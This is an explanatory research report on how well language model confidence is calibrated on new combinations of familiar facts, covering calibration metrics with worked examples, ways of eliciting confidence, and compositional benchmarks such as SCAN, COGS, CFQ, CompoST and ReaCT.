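# Calibration of Language Model Confidence on New Combinations of Familiar Concepts

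## What do calibration and compositional novelty mean?

A language model can answer two questions correctly and still fail a third that combines them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small open models 20 questions of this kind. One asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which requires knowing that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. When Yavuz asked about each step separately, the models made one mistake in 120 answers. On the first wording of the combined questions, each model got 11 or 12 out of 20. The typical error was to give the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark".

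Larger models fail in the same way, but less often. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a combined question wrong even though it answers each step correctly. Across four kinds of task, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably overstate the gap in current systems.

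Error counts don't show how confident the models were. A user has some warning if a model gives "Denmark" a probability of 0.3, but none if it gives 0.95. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told models to answer "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" when genuinely uncertain, which gives a rough indication of confidence. Of 181 errors that they classed as real failures to combine known facts, 27 were refusals and 154 were wrong answers. (Some of the scoring is doubtful, since at least one question has more right answers than the answer key allows.) A finer measure of confidence requires a number.

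### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1, taken from the model or its outputs and interpreted as the probability that an answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial and open models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

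A reliability diagram shows detail that an overall average can hide. It groups answers into "bins" of similar confidence, then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its size:

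$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. The result depends somewhat on the grouping, which varies between papers, so ECE values from different papers are only loosely comparable. Michael and colleagues used ten intervals of equal width plus a separate group for answers given with complete certainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

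For example, suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are right. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The Brier score is calculated without grouping answers. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. In the group at 0.9, the three right answers contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 1.65. In the group at 0.6, the three right answers contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 1.20. The sum, 2.85, divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.285. Miscalibration accounts for 0.045 of this (0.3 squared,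 halved because only the group at 0.9 is miscalibrated). The remaining 0.24 arises because each group contains both right and wrong answers at the same confidence. Recalibrating the model by lowering every 0.9 to 0.6 would remove only the miscalibration, reducing the score to 0.24.

That second part concerns discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ten answers contain 6 right and 4 wrong, which make 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 6 pairs, lower confidence in 6, and the same confidence in 12. AUROC is therefore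 0.5, which means the two confidence levels don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The same ten answers, with other confidences attached, show how far the measures can come apart:

| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on right answers, 0.85 on wrong ones | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
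| 1 on right answers, 0 on wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that always reports its average accuracy, as in the second row, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. Always reporting the overall average gave an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. The model in the third row ranks its answers perfectly, so a user who knew what threshold to use could catch every error, but its confidence scores should not be read as probabilities.

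### Where the confidence comes from

None of these measures depends on how one obtains the confidence, and there are several ways, which can disagree about the same answer.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities, often with a correction for length, gives the probability of the whole answer, but only in that wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, but the model divides the probability between them.

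The same paper introduced two alternatives. One, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. This method works better when the model also sees several other answers it produced to the same question.

P(IK), for "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output of the model to make this estimate, using data they created by sampling many answers to each question and grading them. P(True), by contrast, rates one particular answer.

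Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, either as a number or in words such as "most probably". Researchers can measure it even without access to the model's internals. Geng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration*, note that it often doesn't match token probability. The numbers are also coarse. On one of the tests that Michael and colleagues ran, chat models gave rounded figures about 91% of the time.

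Sampling agreement estimates confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how it generates answers, and taking the share of answers that have the same meaning. The method assumes that an unsure model gives varied answers. A model that answers "Denmark" ten times out of ten would get a confidence of 1.

Probes are small classifiers, often linear, trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They require access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Probes differ little from P(IK), and Xia and colleagues put both under the same heading.

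Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on 11 models, leaving out sampling agreement because it did not fit their design. Most methods gave steady scores when the wording of the prompt or the answer changed. They also tended to give similar scores to answers with different meanings. This is a problem for combined questions, because a score that responds mostly to the question will be nearly the same for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark". All of this concerns short answers. For a long output, such as a program, even deciding what the confidence should refer to is difficult.

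### What counts as a new combination

An input is compositionally novel for a model if its parts are familiar to the model but their combination is not. Both conditions need checking. One correct answer is weak evidence that a fact is familiar, so Yu and colleagues counted a fact as stable only if the model got it right in every one of several rewordings.

The second condition is harder because it concerns the training data. A combination is held-out if the experimenter has controlled or searched that data and knows the combination is absent, and presumed-new if it is only thought to be rare or absent. Most questions put to commercial models are presumed-new at best, and some two-step questions are not new at all. One of Yavuz's chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, but any large collection of web text mentions the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, so a model could answer without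 using the intermediate step, France. Compatible with this, Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect no trace of a film's director in the intermediate layers of a Llama 3 model when it correctly gave the director's birth year. They did not search the training data, so it is not known whether the film and the year appeared together there.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, controlled everything the network saw by training a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on invented facts. Every fact was in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-step chains. None of the test chains appeared in training. The network eventually reached perfect accuracy on new chains when both facts had been used in other chains, and it improved noticeably when only the second fact had. When the second fact had only appeared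 alone, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued. Novelty therefore comes in degrees, since new pairings of facts that the network has already chained are much easier for it than facts in new roles.

Teaching ordinary pretrained models new facts can give a similar guarantee. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of another country. The models repeated the new facts 97–100% of the time. When asked for something that follows from a new fact, such as the head of state of that person's country, they were right about 30% of the time, compared with a little over half for the same chains with the facts they had held before.

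Several other things can make a test input unlike the training data, and they need separating from compositional novelty.

New vocabulary breaks the first condition because a part is unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues asked about events later than the models' training data, stable recall in one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 87.7% to 33.1%. The model did not reliably know all the parts of any combined question about these events, so errors on such questions reflect missing facts.

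A new domain changes the subject or the style, as in a move from trivia to computer code. The parts may then also be unfamiliar, or the task may be different.

Greater length adds more parts or more steps. In the same study Qwen3-8B made no errors on 17 questions that combined two dates and failed all 11 that combined eight. Length was not the only thing at work, however. With the number of facts fixed at four, the failure rate was 38.5% when the model had to pick events later than a given one and 92.9% when it had to rank events in order. (These rates rest on 13 and 14 questions.)

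Greater difficulty is the hardest to separate from novelty, since new combinations are usually more difficult. Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without varying novelty. They asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, then computed the real probability from US life tables. At the narrowest margin, where the task was hardest, the average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. They think the simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy loosely, so that when accuracy drops a long way, confidence drops less. Overconfidence on new combinations could be entirely due to this effect, unless a test compares them with familiar questions that are equally hard.

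### Why calibration on familiar inputs is no guarantee

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular population of questions. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to 1,000 answers, 900 to familiar questions and 100 to new combinations. If it gets 765 of the familiar questions and 35 of the new combinations right, its accuracy is 0.8 and its ECE is zero. On the new combinations alone, it is right 35% of the time and overconfident by 0.45. No calibration measurement on the whole set would reveal this. A measurement on the familiar questions alone would show slight underconfidence.

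The gap can arise because a confidence signal may track something that is only correlated with correctness, such as how familiar the parts of a question are. On familiar questions, a model that has seen all the parts is often right, so such a signal will look calibrated. In a new combination the parts are just as familiar, but accuracy depends on the step that joins them. Suppose a model has confidence 0.95 in each of two facts, and its confidence in the combined answer is the product, about 0.90. On questions like those Yavuz posed, where the models got about 60% right, that signal would be overconfident by about 0.3.

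Much of the evidence that calibration can fail to transfer comes from changes of domain. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, code and story completion. It still helped to tell which questions the model could answer, but its values were poorly calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give a confidence before and after reasoning, improved calibration on question sets from outside its training data but still reports visible departures from the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved from mathematical reasoning to factual questions and found similar overconfidence in verbalized confidence, token probability and P(True). These results make it unsafe to assume that calibration carries over, but they do not establish that new combinations of familiar parts cause the same problem.

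Calibration does not have to fail either. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only how hard each question was, and ignored the answer, had an ECE of 0.01. A model could be well calibrated on new combinations in the same way, by becoming less confident whenever a question requires a second step. If its confidence settled near 0.6 on all of Yavuz's combined questions, it would be close to calibrated on them, but its confidence would still not distinguish "Copenhagen" from "Denmark".

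## How can a test isolate new combinations of familiar parts?

Whoever builds a training set can know which combinations are missing from it. SCAN, COGS and CFQ, three tests of semantic parsing (translating a sentence into a program, database query or meaning graph), rely on this. Their builders generated sentences and translations from a fixed set of rules, then kept certain combinations out of the training set. Those combinations are new to any network trained only on that set.

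### SCAN and COGS

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN in 2018. The task is to translate commands into the actions of an agent moving around a grid, so "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. SCAN has several splits, or ways of dividing the items into training and test sets. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) describes the split closest to the subject of this report. Its training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, translated as JUMP, while other commands appear in combinations. Its test set contains all the longer commands that include "jump", such as "jump twice", which should become JUMP JUMP. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the networks Lake and Baroni tried were almost perfect on a random split and very poor on this one.

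They also did very poorly on a split with short outputs in training and long ones in the test, but that result is harder to interpret. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *The Devil is in the Detail* that the commands in 80% of its test items also involve a composition missing from training, so a failure could come from the length or from the novelty. Their best network got 20% right when training outputs had at most 22 actions and 100% when the limit was 26, which was meant to reduce the number of missing compositions. They conclude that the remaining difficulty came more from the unseen compositions than from the length.

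COGS uses more natural English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, translate each sentence into a logical form that records who did what. One noun, "hedgehog", appears in training only as a subject and in the test only as an object:

- Training: "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes `*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`.
- Test: "The baby liked the hedgehog" becomes `*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2,x1) AND like.theme(x2,x4)`.

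The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the star marks a noun with "the". There are 21 such gaps, with 1,000 test sentences for each. The networks got 96–99% of new sentences without a gap right, but averaged 16–35% on the sentences with gaps.

The word "hedgehog" may not be a familiar part, though. Kim and Linzen gave the network only one training example for each gap that depends on a particular word, because people can learn a word from very few uses. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a poorly learned word rather than a failure to combine.

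The size of the drop also depends on training. On COGS, Csordás and colleagues raised accuracy on held-out combinations from 35% to 65% by training for longer, and to 81% with a few other adjustments. Nearly all of their networks scored 100% on the familiar kind of sentence, however well they handled the held-out combinations, so ordinary validation data did not reveal the difference. On SCAN, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues reached near-perfect accuracy with standard networks by changing the mix of training examples (*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, 2022). A calibration result on one of these splits would likewise be specific to how the network was trained.

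Most of the gaps between training and test in COGS put a familiar word in a new role, but three combine familiar structures in new ways. One puts a phrase such as "on the table" after the subject when training had it only after objects, and the other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply. A network could fail all three and still score 86% overall. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) reports accuracy close to zero on structural cases for every sequence-to-sequence network (the general-purpose type that turns one string of tokens into another) published by then. The nesting cases also mix novelty with length, since training sentences have at most two levels of nesting and test sentences have three to twelve.

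### CFQ and compound divergence

The gaps in SCAN and COGS were chosen by hand. For CFQ, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues measured how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ, and searched for splits that make the difference large (*Measuring Compositional Generalization*, 2019). CFQ's 239,357 questions are about films, people and companies, and each is paired with a query to Freebase, a public database of facts. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, is paired with `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

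A question's atoms are the rules that generated it, and its compounds are the ways those rules combine. In a simplified example from Keysers and colleagues, the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every part of it is familiar, but the combination "Did … direct" is new.

A good split has similar atoms on both sides and different compounds. To measure this, Keysers and colleagues used the Chernoff coefficient, which is 1 for two identical distributions and 0 for two with nothing in common:

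$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of item $k$ in the training and test sets. With $V$ for the training set, $W$ for the test set, and $\mathcal{F}_A$ and $\mathcal{F}_C$ for the frequencies of atoms and compounds, the two divergences are:

$$\mathcal{D}_A(V \| W) = 1 - C_{0.5}\big(\mathcal{F}_A(V) \,\|\, \mathcal{F}_A(W)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{D}_C(V \| W) = 1 - C_{0.1}\big(\mathcal{F}_C(V) \,\|\, \mathcal{F}_C(W)\big)$$

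The compound frequencies are weighted so that a compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one doesn't count twice. The exponent of 0.1 makes the compound measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, because zero raised to that power is still zero, while even a small share becomes fairly close to 1.

For example, suppose two question patterns ("Who" and "Did") and two verbs ("direct" and "produce") combine to make four compounds. The table gives each compound's share of a test set and of two possible training sets.

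| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Did + produce | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Who + produce | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Did + direct | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |

Each pattern and each verb appears in half of the questions in all three sets, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. For training set A, the compound coefficient is

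$$2(0.45^{0.1} \times 0.05^{0.9}) + 2(0.05^{0.1} \times 0.45^{0.9}) \approx 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847,$$

and the compound divergence is about 0.15. For training set B, only the first two compounds contribute. The coefficient is $2(0.5^{0.1} \times 0.05^{0.9}) \approx 0.126$ and the divergence is about 0.87. Removing the last few examples of two compounds accounts for almost all of the difference.

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on random splits and on splits with the largest compound divergence they could reach, which was about 0.7. They kept atom divergence at or below 0.02. Mean accuracy, in percent, was:

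| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

They also made splits at intermediate values of compound divergence, in steps of 0.1. Accuracy on CFQ fell as the divergence rose, while on SCAN it stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, then fell. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%. A common error was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

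This is the best control of novelty among the three tests, but it is incomplete. Training queries in the maximum-divergence splits were still shorter than test queries, averaging 73–84% of their length. Divergence also doesn't determine difficulty. Three CFQ splits have nearly the same divergence, from 0.69 to 0.71, yet the standard transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored 40% on one and about 10% on the other two.

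### Confidence on these tests

A limited search found no study that reports ECE, or any other direct measure of calibration, on the SCAN, COGS or CFQ splits, though one may exist. *Calibrated Interpretation* (2022), a large study of calibration in semantic parsing, uses dialogue and database questions instead.

The nearest result is a side observation by Csordás and colleagues about the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right token, so it is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Loss normally falls as accuracy rises, as it did on familiar COGS sentences. On the COGS gaps and on one maximum-divergence split of CFQ, loss and accuracy rose together.

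To find out why, they divided the CFQ test items into those that the network translated perfectly at some point in training and those that it never did. Loss on the first group shrank towards zero. Loss on the second group spread out and rose so high for some items that the total loss increased. This means that as training went on, the network gave less and less probability to the right tokens on the items it could not translate.

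Growing overconfidence on the errors would produce this pattern, but the loss depends only on the probability of the right token. The remaining probability could have gone to a single wrong token, which would be overconfidence, or to many different ones, which would be closer to calibrated uncertainty. Comparing the probability the network assigns to its own output with its accuracy would show which happened. These networks have about 10 million parameters or fewer on SCAN, COGS and CFQ, so the experiment would take little compute.

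### What pretraining takes away

This control depends on training the network from scratch. Pretraining covers a great deal of text, and plenty of English text uses "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, so the COGS sentence about the baby is not a new use of the word for a pretrained language model.

Pretraining raises the scores. In Orhan (2021), *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, the T5-base network got 32% on the COGS gaps when trained from scratch and 83% after pretraining on mostly English web text, where it may have seen the combinations before. A smaller network pretrained only to translate German into French also got 83%, up from 63% from scratch. Its pretraining included no English, so its gain can't have come from seeing the combinations in English sentences.

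The results were different on the "jump" split of SCAN, where the English T5-base got 94% and a multilingual version of similar size, with less than 5% English in its training text, got 10%. The English model may have learned from its training text that "jump" behaves like other verbs of movement, but this can't be the full explanation, since the German-to-French model got 63%. With pretrained models, the same test can measure different things.

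Researchers outside the company usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on. When the training text is public, they can search it for a phrase, as some work on adjective-noun pairs does. But finding no exact match doesn't guarantee that the combination is new, since a search for "brown cat" would miss "a cat with brown fur". Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, note that even for open models, the training text is so large that one can hardly check for anything beyond exact matches.

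Testing each part separately, as Yavuz did with two-step questions, shows that the parts are familiar but not that the combination is new.

Fresh items give better evidence of novelty. A researcher can write questions about events after the model's training data ends, teach the model invented facts, or generate so many sentences from templates that most have probably never appeared in print. As described earlier, questions about recent events may involve new parts as well as new combinations. Once published, fresh items can also end up in the next model's training data, so they may not be new to that model.

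Testers can easily make new mathematics problems by replacing a number in one problem with the answer to another. For example, a shop packs 6 boxes of 4 pens, and a teacher shares that many pens among 8 pupils. Suppose a model solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second when they stand alone. If its errors are independent, it should solve 81% of the pairs, so only a result below 81% suggests trouble with combining. By the same standard, a model that remains 90% confident on the pairs is overconfident even if combining the problems causes no extra errors.

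Researchers can perturb a problem by changing its numbers or its conditions. Changing the numbers keeps the same combination of steps, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model had memorized the original problem or that the new arithmetic is harder. Changing a condition so that the problem requires a different method can create a new combination of steps, but it can also make the problem harder.

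### CompoST

CompoST also tests parts separately, but with current language models and on a larger scale. Schmidt and colleagues took patterns of linked facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and wrote a question and a database query for each whole pattern and for every connected piece of it. Two of the questions for pieces are "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" Together they contain everything needed for the larger question of who is both married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

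The test has three versions, with 2,803 questions each. The training set contains pieces with up to 75% of the links in the full pattern in the easy version, 50% in the medium and 25% in the hard. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when a query returns all the right answers and no wrong ones. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini after further training on the pieces. It scored 0.45 on the easy test set, 0.26 on the medium and 0.09 on the hard. When the prompt contained worked examples covering every link in the question, the best scores were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51.

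The fall from 0.45 to 0.09 mixes the effect of new combinations with the effect of size, because the test questions were larger than the training questions, especially in the hard version. With prompting alone, the parts themselves were not reliably familiar, since the best model scored only 0.51 on single-link questions in the hard version. Further training fixed this, raising scores on the training questions above 0.9. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

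Schmidt and colleagues calculated a second score that counts a right answer as a success only if the model also got every piece of the question right. A right answer with a wrong piece counts against the model because it must have reached the answer some other way. No model scored above 0.31 on this measure on the test questions unless the prompt supplied the pieces. Both scores measure correctness, and Schmidt and colleagues do not report the models' confidence. The design would suit a calibration study well because researchers could compare a model's confidence in each combined question with its confidence and accuracy on the pieces.

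### ReaCT and selection by uncertainty

The ReaCT benchmark uses new combinations found in ordinary text. In *Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Zheng and Lapata (2022) took one collection of German–English translations as the training set and used three steps to pick test sentences from another, much larger one.

1. They discarded every sentence with a word that occurs fewer than three times in the training set. About 1.3 million sentences remained.
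2. They counted the smallest number of word sequences, each occurring more than three times in training, that could be joined to make up the sentence, and divided it by the sentence's length. "But what can we do about this?" needs only two pieces for eight tokens (punctuation included), a ratio of 0.25. "You have disabled your javascript!" needs five for six, a ratio of 0.83. They kept the 60,000 sentences with the highest ratios.
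3. They trained ten translation models that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how much the ten disagreed on each sentence. The 2,000 sentences with the most disagreement were mostly illegible, so they threw these out and drew 3,000 at random from the next 18,000.

Zheng and Lapata's third step excluded "Please report all changes here". That sentence's ratio is also 0.83, but the models largely agreed on it, with an uncertainty of 0.054 compared with 0.274 for the sentence about javascript.

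This is a sensible way to build a difficult translation test, which was the purpose. It can't fairly test whether uncertainty tracks error, because uncertainty was used to select the sentences. Any finding that such models are less certain on ReaCT than on ordinary sentences would follow from that selection. The third step also removes the sentences that the ten models agree on and get wrong, which are the overconfident errors that a calibration study needs to count.

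A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that a pool contains 1,000 new combinations. The models agree on 400 of them and get 100 wrong, and they disagree on 600 and get 360 wrong. In the full pool, agreement is a useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.67, but it misses 100 of the 460 errors. Keeping only the 600 combinations on which the models disagree removes those 100 confident errors. If there are only these two levels of uncertainty, the AUROC also falls to 0.5, even though the models haven't changed. A fair test would use all 60,000 sentences from the second step, or a random sample of them.

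This problem would be smaller if the test measured the confidence of a different model, one not used in the selection. Some of it would remain, because the same sentences tend to be difficult for different models.

### Three grades of evidence

Studies of confidence vary widely in how well they establish that a combination was new, and they can be sorted into three grades on that basis.

| Grade | What the experimenter knows | Example | What overconfidence would show |
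|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combination | The combination is absent from the training data | The networks that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch on COGS | Confidence does not fall enough on new combinations, provided that equally hard familiar items do better |
| Presumed-new combination | The combination is probably rare or absent | GPT-4o-mini on the questions of Schmidt and colleagues | The same, with the added doubt that the model may have met some of the combinations |
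| General shift | The test differs from training in domain, style, difficulty or some other way | The parser that Lin and colleagues tested on seven unfamiliar collections of text | Calibration can fail outside the training data, for any of several reasons |

A grade applies to a model and a test together. The combinations missing from COGS's training set are held-out for a network trained from scratch, but at best presumed-new for a model pretrained on English. ReaCT's test sentences are held-out combinations, at least as strings of words, for models trained only on its training set. However, they also come from a different source, so the test mixes new combinations with a general shift in the data.

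The last example in the table comes from *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2023). The parser's confidence was informative on unfamiliar text. On the two largest collections, accuracy was below 50% where confidence was lowest. But the collections differ from the training data in subject and style, and probably in vocabulary. Any of these differences may have affected the parser's confidence, so the result doesn't show whether confidence would also fall when only the combination is new.

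## How is confidence measured when an answer has many parts?

A calibration test needs one confidence for each answer graded right or wrong. A semantic parser gives a probability for each token of its program or meaning graph instead, so researchers have to choose how to combine these probabilities and whether to judge the answer as a whole or part by part. These choices matter on new combinations because most tokens in such an answer are routine, and any doubt may be confined to the one or two tokens that join the parts.

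### From token probabilities to one number

Three common ways to measure confidence in a whole answer are to multiply its token probabilities, take the smallest, or take the mean. Suppose the answer is a program of ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one with 0.5. The product is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.46. The minimum is 0.5 and the mean is about 0.94. If a system runs programs without asking the user whenever confidence is above 0.8, it will run this one without asking only if it uses the mean.

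Other answers show what each method hides:

| Token probabilities | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Ten at 0.925 | 0.46 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Seven at 0.99, three at 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Ninety-nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.985 |

The product has the clearest meaning. Each token's probability is conditional on the earlier tokens, so the product is exactly the probability the model gives this sequence, with no assumption that the tokens are independent. But it doesn't show which tokens are uncertain, since the first two rows have the same product. It also falls with length, and it falls just as much when probability is split between two harmless spellings as when it is split between two meanings. Some researchers correct for length by taking the tenth root of a ten-token product, but this turns 0.46 into 0.92,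 which obscures the low-probability token almost as much as the mean does.

The minimum depends only on the token with the lowest confidence, so it ignores how many others are nearly as low. The mean hides a low-confidence token among high-confidence ones, especially in long answers. *Calibrated Interpretation*, by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Benjamin Van Durme, points out that this is a particular problem for programs, because the grammar makes many tokens easy to predict. For example, most queries in SQL, the usual language for databases, begin with SELECT. The paper therefore uses the minimum, which had much lower calibration error than the mean for two of the three models compared.

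Averaging confidence over a whole answer can hide doubt about a new combination. A network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject can still write most of the logical form for the COGS sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog" from familiar patterns. The new combination affects only the few tokens that make the hedgehog the thing liked, so low confidence in them would barely lower the mean for the whole formula.

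Neither the minimum nor the mean is the probability of any event, so there is no reason to expect either to be calibrated without adjustment. Platt scaling is a common adjustment. It takes a score $s$ and fits two weights, $w_0$ and $w_1$, on answers already marked right or wrong:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1 z)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 0.5$, for example, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 stays the same. As long as $w_1$ is positive, the ranking of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either.

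*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) extends Platt scaling to use several scores. The additional scores measure how often each clause of a query recurs across the model's other outputs for the same question. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, this can change how queries rank by confidence, because a query with one clause that rarely recurs can drop below a query whose clauses all recur. Both methods learn their weights from the answers used for fitting. If those answers contain only familiar combinations, the adjustment may be wrong for new ones.

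### Correct preceding tokens or the model's own

Marking individual tokens is difficult because one extra word puts every later word in the wrong position, as when the reference (the program counted as correct) is `SELECT name FROM singer` and the model writes `SELECT DISTINCT name FROM singer`. Researchers avoid this with teacher forcing, in which they give the model the correct tokens up to some point and check only the next one. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme measured token-level calibration this way, but based the model's confidence in whole programs on its own output.

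Calibration can look very different when measured on single tokens and on whole answers. Suppose that after any correct beginning, a model gets the next token right 99% of the time and has confidence 0.99 in it. Its token-level ECE is zero, but it gets only about 37% of 100-token programs entirely right. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a matching confidence of about 0.37 in the whole program, while averaging them gives 0.99, which is too high by 0.62.

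Teacher forcing also doesn't measure the model's confidence after it makes an error. A parser that has put the hedgehog in the wrong role may complete the formula with high confidence, because the remaining tokens fit what it has already written.

Routine tokens can also hide overconfidence on other tokens, just as familiar questions can hide it on new combinations. Suppose 5% of tokens join parts in new ways, and the model has confidence 0.9 in each of these but gets only half of them right. If it is calibrated on all the others, its token-level ECE is only 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.02.

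### Right answers in another form

A model can also appear overconfident because of how its answers are scored. Exact-match scoring counts a program as right only if it is identical to the reference. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme note that this rejects `x < 5 AND x > 0` when the reference is `x > 0 AND x < 5`. Some of the confident errors they examined differed from the reference only in using single instead of double quotation marks.

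In other cases, the request is ambiguous. One request was to "List the number of different series names and contents" in a table of television channels. The model's query counted the names and listed the contents, while the reference counted both. The model's reading is legitimate, but exact match scores it as an error.

Suppose a model writes 100 queries, each with confidence 0.8, and 80 of them return what the user wanted. If 20 of those 80 are written differently from the reference query, exact match marks them wrong and gives an accuracy of 60%. The model then appears overconfident by 0.2, although its confidence matches the share of its queries that work.

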